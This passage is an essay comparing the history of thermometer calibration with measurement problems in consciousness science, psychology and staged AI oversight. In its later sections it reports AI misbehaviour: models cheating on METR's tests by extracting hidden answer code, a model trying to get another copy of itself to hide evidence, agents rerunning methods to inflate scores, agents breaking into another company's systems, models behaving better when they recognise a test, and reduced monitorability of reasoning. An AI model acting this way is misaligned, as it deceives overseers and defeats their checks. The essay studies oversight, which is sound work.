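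Sceptics argue that researchers can't calibrate reports of conscious experience because they have nothing better to compare them with. Michel replies in *Calibration in Consciousness Science* that early investigators calibrated thermoscopes against touch, which they knew to be unreliable. He proposes two principles that are usually true. People are more likely to be conscious of something if they can respond meaningfully to it, and they can usually tell whether they are conscious of it. Researchers can then use performance to correct reports in some cases and reports to correct performance in others.

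Michel also describes a successful correction. In an experiment by Fleming and Dolan, participants decided whether a briefly shown string of letters was a word, then bet either £5 or 50 pence that they were right. A high bet was meant to show that they had seen the letters clearly, but someone who hates losing money might bet low even after a clear view. Fleming and Dolan calculated how an unbiased person and a loss-averse person would bet at each level of accuracy, and the participants behaved like the loss-averse one. Other researchers then designed bets in which nobody could lose money. The Royal Society's committee similarly calculated the error from cool mercury in a thermometer's stem, then found a way to avoid it.

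A harder question is whether a measure responds to awareness at all. Ramsøy and Overgaard's Perceptual Awareness Scale, which dates from 2004, asks people to choose between "no experience", "brief glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image". *The Perceptual Awareness Scale* (Overgaard and Sandberg, 2021) reports that it has become increasingly popular. Michel argues in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness* that the ratings may show how clear the image is rather than how conscious the person is of it. People who give higher ratings tend to perform better, but a sharp, bright image would raise both whatever the level of awareness.

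Thermometry had a similar problem. Two air thermoscopes open to the atmosphere might agree perfectly in a cellar kept at a steady temperature, but both readings would change with the weather because the instruments also respond to air pressure.

The answer affects what researchers conclude about the brain. Studies with the scale tend to link awareness to a signal towards the back of the brain that peaks about 200 milliseconds after the image appears. If the ratings measure clarity, this signal may only show the brain constructing a clear image, and awareness could be linked to a later signal further forward. *No Validity Without a Theory*, a reply to Michel, argues that his objection depends on theoretical assumptions that supporters of the scale probably don't share. This may be true, but then supporters have to settle some of the theory before they can interpret the ratings.

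Mckilliam thinks iteration worked for temperature because there was a single phenomenon to find. With consciousness there may be several related phenomena, such as the brain making information widely available, monitoring its own states, or combining what the senses detect. Researchers might arrive at different ones depending on whether they trust reports or performance more. They already disagree about blindsight. Michel thinks the patients' reports are a good reason to distrust performance in this case, while the philosopher Ian Phillips thinks the patients have weak conscious vision and say "unseen" because they are cautious. Mckilliam remains fairly optimistic, and suggests that researchers may agree more than they seem to about starting from reports.

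Researchers agree on some clear cases. In Michel's example, a large picture of a squirrel stays in plain view for three seconds, and nobody doubts that a participant who presses a button on seeing it is conscious of it. Such cases resemble a thermometer's fixed points for ice and boiling water, which leave the scale between them undetermined. But unlike thermometer makers, who can compare two instruments in the same bath, researchers can't compare two people's reports of the same experience, because no two people can report on the same one.

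### Psychology and elections

*The problem of coordination and the pursuit of structural constraints in psychology* (Kellen, 2021) uses the history of thermometry to explain why psychology has progressed slowly. Psychologists face the problem of nomic measurement when they infer, for example, the strength of a memory from a test score. Kellen argues that data alone can't determine the function that connects the two.

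Suppose one group's average score on a memory test falls from 90 to 70 over a week, and another's falls from 50 to 30. Judged by the scores, both groups forgot the same amount. But if the strength of a memory is the square of the score divided by 100, the first group fell from 81 to 49 and the second from 25 to 9, so the first group forgot twice as much. The test results fit both descriptions. Thermometer makers had the same difficulty choosing between *t* and *t*²/100 until thermodynamics, together with measurements of heat, gave them a reason to prefer one. Psychology rarely has a theory that provides such a reason, although Kellen thinks some solutions are available.

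Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, finds the same circularity in arguments that democracy is good at making correct decisions. We would need to know that the election was reliable to know that the decision was correct, and vice versa.

Supporters often appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters choose independently between two options and each is right slightly more often than not, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if misleading arguments reduce each voter's accuracy to 49 per cent, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time. In both cases, adding voters makes the outcome more predictable. Williams finds it very hard to tell which case we are in, because people disagree about which decisions were correct.

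### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins found the same circle in physics and called it the experimenters' regress in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. His main example is the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium cylinders, which he expected to vibrate when a wave passed. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing.

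Weber could reply that his critics' detectors were not good enough. A good detector finds gravitational waves if they are there, but physicists need a good detector to know whether they are there. Collins concluded that experiments alone could not break the circle, and that the physicists ended the dispute partly by social means, such as judging who was competent.

The physicist and historian Allan Franklin replied that Weber's critics had good reasons to reject his results. They could calibrate a detector with a substitute signal, by giving the cylinder a small electrical push of known strength and checking whether the detector registered it. Weber's method of analysing the data picked up these pushes less well than theirs did. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape, for which his method was better. Some critics then used his method on their own data and still found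 nothing.

Collins answered that a substitute signal helps only if real waves affect the cylinder in a similar way, which was one of the points in dispute. He is right that calibration rests on an assumption, and Wedgwood's experience with clay and silver shows how badly such an assumption can fail. But some of the evidence against Weber didn't depend on that assumption, or on knowing what a gravitational wave looks like. Weber had reported that his detector and another group's registered signals at the same moments, when in fact the two records were about four hours apart because the groups had used different time standards. His critics also found an error in his computer program that produced false matches.

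Thermometer makers avoided much of the regress because they could use melting ice as a substitute for the missing standard almost from the start. Psychiatry perhaps has the most to learn from this, since no patient's diagnosis can be independently established with certainty.

### Warning signs

These cases suggest several reasons to distrust a process of repeated correction, even if it seems to be going well:

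- The corrections are not shrinking, or are shrinking so slowly that a large error could remain.
- People who start from different assumptions arrive at different answers.
- The final value changes when someone alters a detail that should not matter, such as the size of the vessel.
- Different methods give widely scattered results, and someone takes an average instead of asking why.
- Investigators use the suspect instrument to dismiss evidence against it, as Gmelin did with the frozen barometer.
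- Nobody can produce a case whose answer is known independently, or say in advance which result would count against the method.

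## AI oversight schemes that build trust in stages

Psychiatrists have no patient whose diagnosis is certain, and people who train AI systems on difficult work are in a similar position. Developers train language models partly by having a person pick the better of two answers, then making answers like it more likely. This works for a summary of a short article, because the person can read the article. When the answers are proofs the person can't follow or programs too long to read, the person can only pick the one that looks better.

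Supervising AI on work beyond people's competence raises the problem of nomic measurement again. The quantity to measure is the quality of the work, and the visible sign of it is a person's rating. Finding out how those ratings go wrong would require correct grades for the work, which nobody has. Scalable oversight is the search for a way around this problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes its aim as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

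Many of the proposals are forms of staged oversight, in which developers rely on the trust earned by one generation or level of AI system when they check or approve the next. A trusted model might help grade, train or test a stronger one, or good results at one level might allow developers to start a larger training run or release a model more widely.

### Two proposals from 2018

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. It begins by trusting people to split a hard question into easier ones and to combine the answers. It then goes round a loop:

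1. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer alone and splits it into smaller questions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person, who now has better assistants, moves on to harder questions.

The three researchers tried this on small computing problems, with a short program in place of the person. In one problem, a table sends each number to another, and the model must find where a number ends up after many steps. Sixty-four steps are 32 steps done twice, so a model that can manage 32 can supply the training answers for 64. The models learned to solve the problems without seeing correct answers, though somewhat more slowly than models trained on them.

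The loop doesn't check the final answers against the truth, so mistakes can build up. If the model is right 99 per cent of the time on 32 steps, two runs in a row, making 64 steps, are both right about 98 per cent of the time. A model trained on those 64-step answers would be right about 96 per cent of the time on 128 steps, unless further training removed some of the errors. The method also works only on questions that people know how to split, and questions that call for a new idea may not be among them.

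Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, splits up the grading instead of the question. Developers train a reward model to predict which results people would prefer, then use its scores to train a second model to do the task. This relies on people finding it easier to judge a result than to produce one. If judging is also too hard, developers train helper models to do parts of it, each with its own reward model. To grade a long novel, one helper might summarise the plot and another look for inconsistencies.

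The scheme works only if people can judge the helpers' narrower work and the helpers' reports are enough to judge the whole. A person who checks each summary carefully could still miss a fault that no helper was looking for. Leike and colleagues presented the scheme as a research plan and did not test whether it works over several levels.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Nobody can yet test directly whether people can supervise models far more capable than themselves. In December 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI instead had a small model supervise a large one, as a stand-in for a human supervising a superhuman system. They called the effect they were looking for weak-to-strong generalization.

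They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then trained the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which showed how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure was the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

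where each term is a score on the same test. If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the copy with correct labels 90, the student has recovered 15 / 30, or half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor's mistakes perfectly would recover nothing.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Changing the training to favour confident answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor, raised the figure to nearly 80 per cent. This was probably because GPT-4 had already learned much of what the tasks required, and the labels only had to indicate which of its abilities to use.

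The results were much worse on the task closest to everyday practice, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, where the students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap. Burns and colleagues also tried supervision in stages, with the small model supervising a slightly larger one, which supervised the next. This helped considerably with chess puzzles but made little difference on the other tasks.

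Burns and colleagues knew all the correct answers, so they could measure how much of the stronger model's ability each method recovered. Developers supervising a superhuman model could not make that measurement. Burns and colleagues also warned that human errors might be easier for a future model to imitate than GPT-2's errors were for GPT-4, because so much of the future model's training data would come from people.

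Later researchers handed part of the work to AI agents. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether models that already help build their successors could also help align them, meaning make them behave as people intend. The agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weak model's supervision, and Anthropic reported that they outperformed human researchers. According to Jengar's news report, *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (2026), human researchers recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 per cent in five, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents improved so quickly partly because every attempt received a score, and those scores again depended on known answers.

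### How the chance of success falls with the gap

Regulators set numerical limits on the failure rates of aircraft and nuclear reactors, but most arguments for staged oversight included no numbers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to supply some in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent, and rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent.

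The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer has even odds against an opponent with the same rating, and wins 1 game in 11 against one rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking based on users' votes. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise linearly with general ability, and flatten again once the model plays as well as anyone can. Models that played a simple counting game followed this pattern.

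They then calculated the chance that staged oversight works, if a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. The table gives this chance for a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

| Game | Overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
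| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. In all four games, the chance of successful oversight generally falls further as the gap widens. The figure for Backdoor Code is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that even the strongest attackers won little more than half their games against the weakest auditors.

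Whether several small steps beat one large one depends on who wins when the two sides are equally capable. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill to both sides. Let *A* be the overseer's advantage over an equally capable opponent, in Elo points, and *D* the gap in general ability to cover. If the developers cover it in *n* equal steps, the overseer is ahead by *A* − *D*/*n* at every step and has to win every time. The chance of this is

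*P* = [1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400))]^*n*.

In the two cases below, a single step succeeds equally often:

| Steps | No advantage (*A* = 0, *D* = 400) | Large advantage (*A* = 800, *D* = 1,200) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 75.1% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 83.1% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 75.5% |

An overseer with no advantage is behind at every step, however small, so extra steps only add chances to lose. If the overseer has a large advantage, smaller steps put it well ahead each time. Seven steps are best in this example, and beyond that the added risk outweighs the gain.

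In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the overseer's skill grew faster with general ability than the opponent's, so the best number of steps rose with the gap in general ability between them. In Backdoor Code, the opponent's skill grew faster, and two steps were best only for a middle range of gaps. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts ahead and gains more from extra ability.

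The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a system becomes trustworthy once its overseer has beaten it. The result depends heavily on the second assumption, yet winning a game of Mafia against a model does not make that model honest. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may affect one another, and that they produced deception only by instructing the models to deceive.

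They also point out that developers would have to succeed repeatedly. If each new generation brought a 10 per cent chance of losing control for good, the chance of still being in control would fall below one half by the seventh.

### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find training methods that correct a model's bad behaviour. Their work, done in an Anthropic fellowship programme, followed Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, whose agent had reduced failures such as political bias with little human help. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures:

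| Failure | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage |
| Deception | Stating something false, under pressure, against its own knowledge |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support |
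| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting the measure of success instead of doing the task |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a method and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmark tests. The agents never saw the test questions and could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

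Chen and colleagues scored a method on each benchmark by the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. A method that raised a model's result from 0.6 to 0.9 out of 1 closed 0.3 of the remaining 0.4, or 75 per cent. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not known about. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. The variety of tests mattered, because the improvement did not carry over when the agents worked on only one benchmark.

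The summary also reports that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, which is too generous. Chen and colleagues' appendix shows that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed the check because it used so few test questions that it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20 per cent. The agents' margin over the single best human proposal was much smaller, about 20 per cent.

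The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. In a fairer test of human guidance, half of 60 further runs began from a researcher's idea. Those runs did no better than the ones in which the agents chose their own direction.

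A second Claude model read the agents' code before training. Afterwards, monitors searched the records for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a higher score. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. Because Claude models proposed the methods, checked for cheating and ran many of the tests, they might all have missed the same errors.

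One experiment approximates one generation of AI models aligning the next. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score in simulated conversations. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72 per cent. Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 (158 against 156 on an index from the research group Epoch AI), and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

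Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measured, so that the result would not depend on fallible human judgment. The agents therefore worked where a standard existed. They say their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, or to failures too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test.

### Permission to go on

Developers can also rely on human review and ordinary tests, and use the results to decide whether to continue. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model whose dangerous capabilities reach a "High" threshold, and during development as well if they reach a "Critical" threshold.

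OpenAI applied this in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models to see how they behaved and to test its safeguards, using the small runs to predict the behaviour of the large one.

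On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, calling for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

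A Chinese news report on the guidelines, by Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"), describes the procedure:

- The training team argues that its alignment training, its containment of the model and its monitoring are good enough.
- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team must answer it.
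- Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time.
- If a new problem might undermine the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI activates a plan to pause every affected run.

The last two rules matter because they let OpenAI withdraw permission after granting it. But OpenAI employees both make the case and judge it, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. Companies can also change such rules. Firstpost reported that in February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to halt training when a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle.

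*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how the argument might go if AI systems did some of the checking. It considers a slightly superhuman system that a company uses internally to automate AI research. Developers would train the system through debate and keep training it while it works, to correct mistakes as they appeared. The sketch claims only that this might be enough where a few mistakes are tolerable.

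In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next. In the research stage, models work in sealed environments without live internet access, because the company cannot yet rely on their alignment. Employees then use them for practical work, and finally the public does. As a model gains access, OpenAI depends less on containment and more on alignment and controls built into the product. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sealed environments, so earlier models help test the barriers that will hold later ones.

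Some models have failed to reach the next stage. In September OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks.

Other models have passed a stage when they should not have. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use, in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own tests in September, after investigating security incidents that involved its models. Its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment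 of this severity was present", and it has since added tests for those behaviours.

At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that developers across the industry earn permission to build more capable AI in stages. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor what the model is doing, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have improved.

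## Whether staged AI oversight can work as thermometry did

All staged schemes need to measure reliably how capable or trustworthy AI systems are, even as the systems change. Some writers have compared this problem with thermometry. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends the history of measurement as an initial guide, because tests of AI often have no coherent theory behind them. *On inventing temperature and the realness of properties* makes a closer comparison. It was written by an employee of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, who ran a book club there on Chang's book.

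The METR employee uses temperature to explain why agreement between measurements matters. Fire makes things feel hotter, snow makes them feel colder, and ice melts as it warms. These facts could have separate causes, but because they go together we suspect a single cause, which we call temperature once we find it. When methods with different designs agree, they are probably measuring such a cause.

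AI capability is less likely than temperature to be a single quantity. If one model is better at writing Python programs and another at translating Latin, which of them is more capable depends on the tasks we care about. It is also unclear whether to test a model alone or together with the software that lets it use tools. And to infer what a system can do from its capability score, we also need a score for the difficulty of each task, a requirement with no close parallel in thermometry.

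Thermometer makers also benefited from five conditions that staged oversight would have to meet or replace:

1. Their starting standard, the sense of touch, was good enough to build on.
2. Old and new instruments overlapped, so people could compare them.
3. The errors of different instruments were largely independent.
4. Temperature did not react to measurement.
5. Errors had time to surface, and they did little harm in the meantime.

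### Human judgment as the starting standard

Staged oversight starts from human judgment, which, like touch, is fallible but useful. How useful it is depends on the kind of work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ranks research by how hard it is to evaluate. Tasks in which success means raising a number are the easiest. Experimental work on alignment is harder to judge, but experiments still give feedback. Conceptual research is hardest, because people can often evaluate it only by thinking about it. In a reply to a reader, Carlsmith says that human evaluation has a decent record in fields like biology, physics and computer science, or at least a better one than in philosophy and futurism.

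A fallible starting standard can still be useful. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) argues that checking a measure against explicit criteria "does not privilege (fallible) humans over (fallible) AI". If a person and a model disagree, the concept may be ambiguous or the instructions incomplete, and researchers can refine them. Chang's principle of respect similarly allows researchers to start from an old standard and later correct it.

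However, touch had an advantage that human judgment of AI lacks. Nobody selected fires and snow for their ability to fool a hand, whereas developers train models to produce answers that people rate highly. The research organisation Forethought discusses this danger in *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an article about AI tools that help people work out what is true. Coding agents are so good partly because programmers can check whether code works, but it is much harder to tell whether a conceptual explanation clarifies something or is merely satisfying to read. Training models on what people find helpful could therefore make their explanations more persuasive without making them more accurate.

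Many safety tests don't start from human judgment. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), the "truth" in such a benchmark typically comes from an automated labeller or another language model. Only 79 of the benchmarks it covers, or 38 per cent, base their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. A developer who uses the other benchmarks is like someone who trusts a thermoscope without comparing it with touch.

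### Where old and new checks overlap

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known scale for AI capability. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task on which it succeeds in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a professional software engineer. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), typically about four engineers attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful engineers' times. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's estimate.

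Just as a thermometer maker needs two fixed points, METR needs some tasks that the system can do and others that it can't. This is getting harder. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it submitted partial work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

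| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It has warned on its estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you're barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots.

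METR could see that its scale had failed because it calculated the answer in several ways, much as Regnault varied the glass of his thermometers. Gmelin had no such warning when his mercury thermometer began to freeze. METR then used other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, along with the long-term trend, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

Metrologists compare an old scale with a new one where both work, and METR has done the same. In January 2026 it replaced its task set with a larger one and measured some of the same models on both. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 per cent. The ratio of GPT-5's estimate to that of the second GPT-4 version therefore became 3.6 times as large (1.55 / 0.43), although neither model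 had changed.

The rate at which time horizons doubled stayed within the old estimate's margin of error. But METR had calculated that margin for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the old and new sets shared many tasks. The estimates also depend on the choice of analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' estimates by up to 20 per cent.

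Nguyen and Fithian found that the scale is also uneven. Let *p* be the chance that a system completes a task that takes people *t* minutes. The simpler of their two models is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β*f*(log₂ *t*),

where α is the system's ability, β is a positive constant and *f* converts human time into difficulty for an AI system. METR's method assumes that *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it be any rising curve and fitted it to METR's results for 26 systems on 228 tasks. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

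Thermometer makers had the same problem, because equal steps on a mercury thermometer did not match equal steps on an alcohol or water one. But when Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities directly, without converting them into human time, the results matched METR's published figures almost perfectly after one simple rescaling. METR's comparisons between systems may therefore be sounder than its conversion of them into hours.

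The longest tasks in METR's set take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the curve to stay straight beyond that, so extending the line would repeat Wedgwood's mistake with clay. A set of tasks also becomes less useful as systems improve, because a task that every new system can solve no longer distinguishes between them. Melting ice, as a fixed point, was as useful to Callendar as to the Royal Society's committee.

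Evidence from real work conflicts with METR's scale where the two can be compared. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examines data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He concludes that systems do much worse on real research work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. He attributes this partly to benchmarks that include only tasks a program can mark as right or wrong. The real-work figures may be distorted too, since employees choose what to hand over and may hand over harder work as the systems improve.

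METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgment than on coding.

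### Whether AI judges make the same mistakes

If one model checks another, their agreement is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. In 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues examined this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two accurate models will agree often just by being right. They therefore measured how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

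similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 90 per cent of questions with four possible answers. If their errors are independent, both are right 81 per cent of the time, and they pick the same wrong answer 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 of the time, or about 0.3 per cent. The expected agreement is 81.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 88 per cent, their similarity is 6.7 / 18.7, or about 0.36. (The published measure also uses the probabilities that each model gives to its answers.)

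Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for how accurate the judged models were. They also found that different models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. Another 2025 study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Elliot Kim and colleagues, covered more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

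This is the situation in the earlier probability example, where adding judges with a shared error made unanimous verdicts less reliable. Taking the second judge from another company may not help much, perhaps because developers train on much of the same text. Physicists could explain why measurements with crystals did not depend on the viscosity of air, but nobody can yet give a comparable reason to expect two language models to fail in different ways.

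On the other hand, overseers can measure the similarity using only a set of questions with known answers. Regnault could not do this for his air thermometers. Overseers can then choose judges that differ, or combine models with human reviewers and ordinary software tests. Differences can also help in training. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model learned more from a weak supervisor when the two knew different things.

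Measurements can also agree without being right if they follow different properties that happen to move together in the range where people test them. A footnote to the METR employee's essay credits this point to Claude Opus 4.5, which had reviewed a draft. Honesty and looking honest, for example, go together while people can check the answers, but they may diverge once people can't.

### Systems that recognise a test

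A cold thermometer cools the water it measures, but the effect is small and a physicist can calculate it. The water also doesn't change its behaviour because somebody is studying it.

An AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that during one OpenAI training run, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning showed that it recognised a test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. Their experiments also indicated that models act covertly less often when they think they are being tested.

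Even a modest effect of this kind can spoil a comparison between generations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tasks that it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. The rate that testers measure will then be:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Measured misbehaviour | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 20.6% | 7.9% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 10% |

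The measured rate falls almost tenfold, which looks like excellent progress, but the model behaves no better in real use.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and the incidents OpenAI reported to METR included the model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR still found the visible misbehaviour reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR says it could become *more* concerned if future models show far fewer faults, since they may have learned to avoid detection. Regnault, by contrast, always counted fewer disagreements in a thermometer's favour.

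METR adds that outside testers can't settle the matter before a model's release, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Overseers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. However, OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability, meaning how well overseers can detect what a model is doing, was lower for GPT-6 Astra. One concern is how much a model can do without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" is chain of thought, the written reasoning) estimates that Astra, without written reasoning, succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour. The same researchers,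 using data up to April 2026, had forecast that models might pass 7 minutes on this measure by 2028. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning could miss thinking that would take a person a quarter of an hour or more. Projects that take days probably still leave a record for overseers to read.

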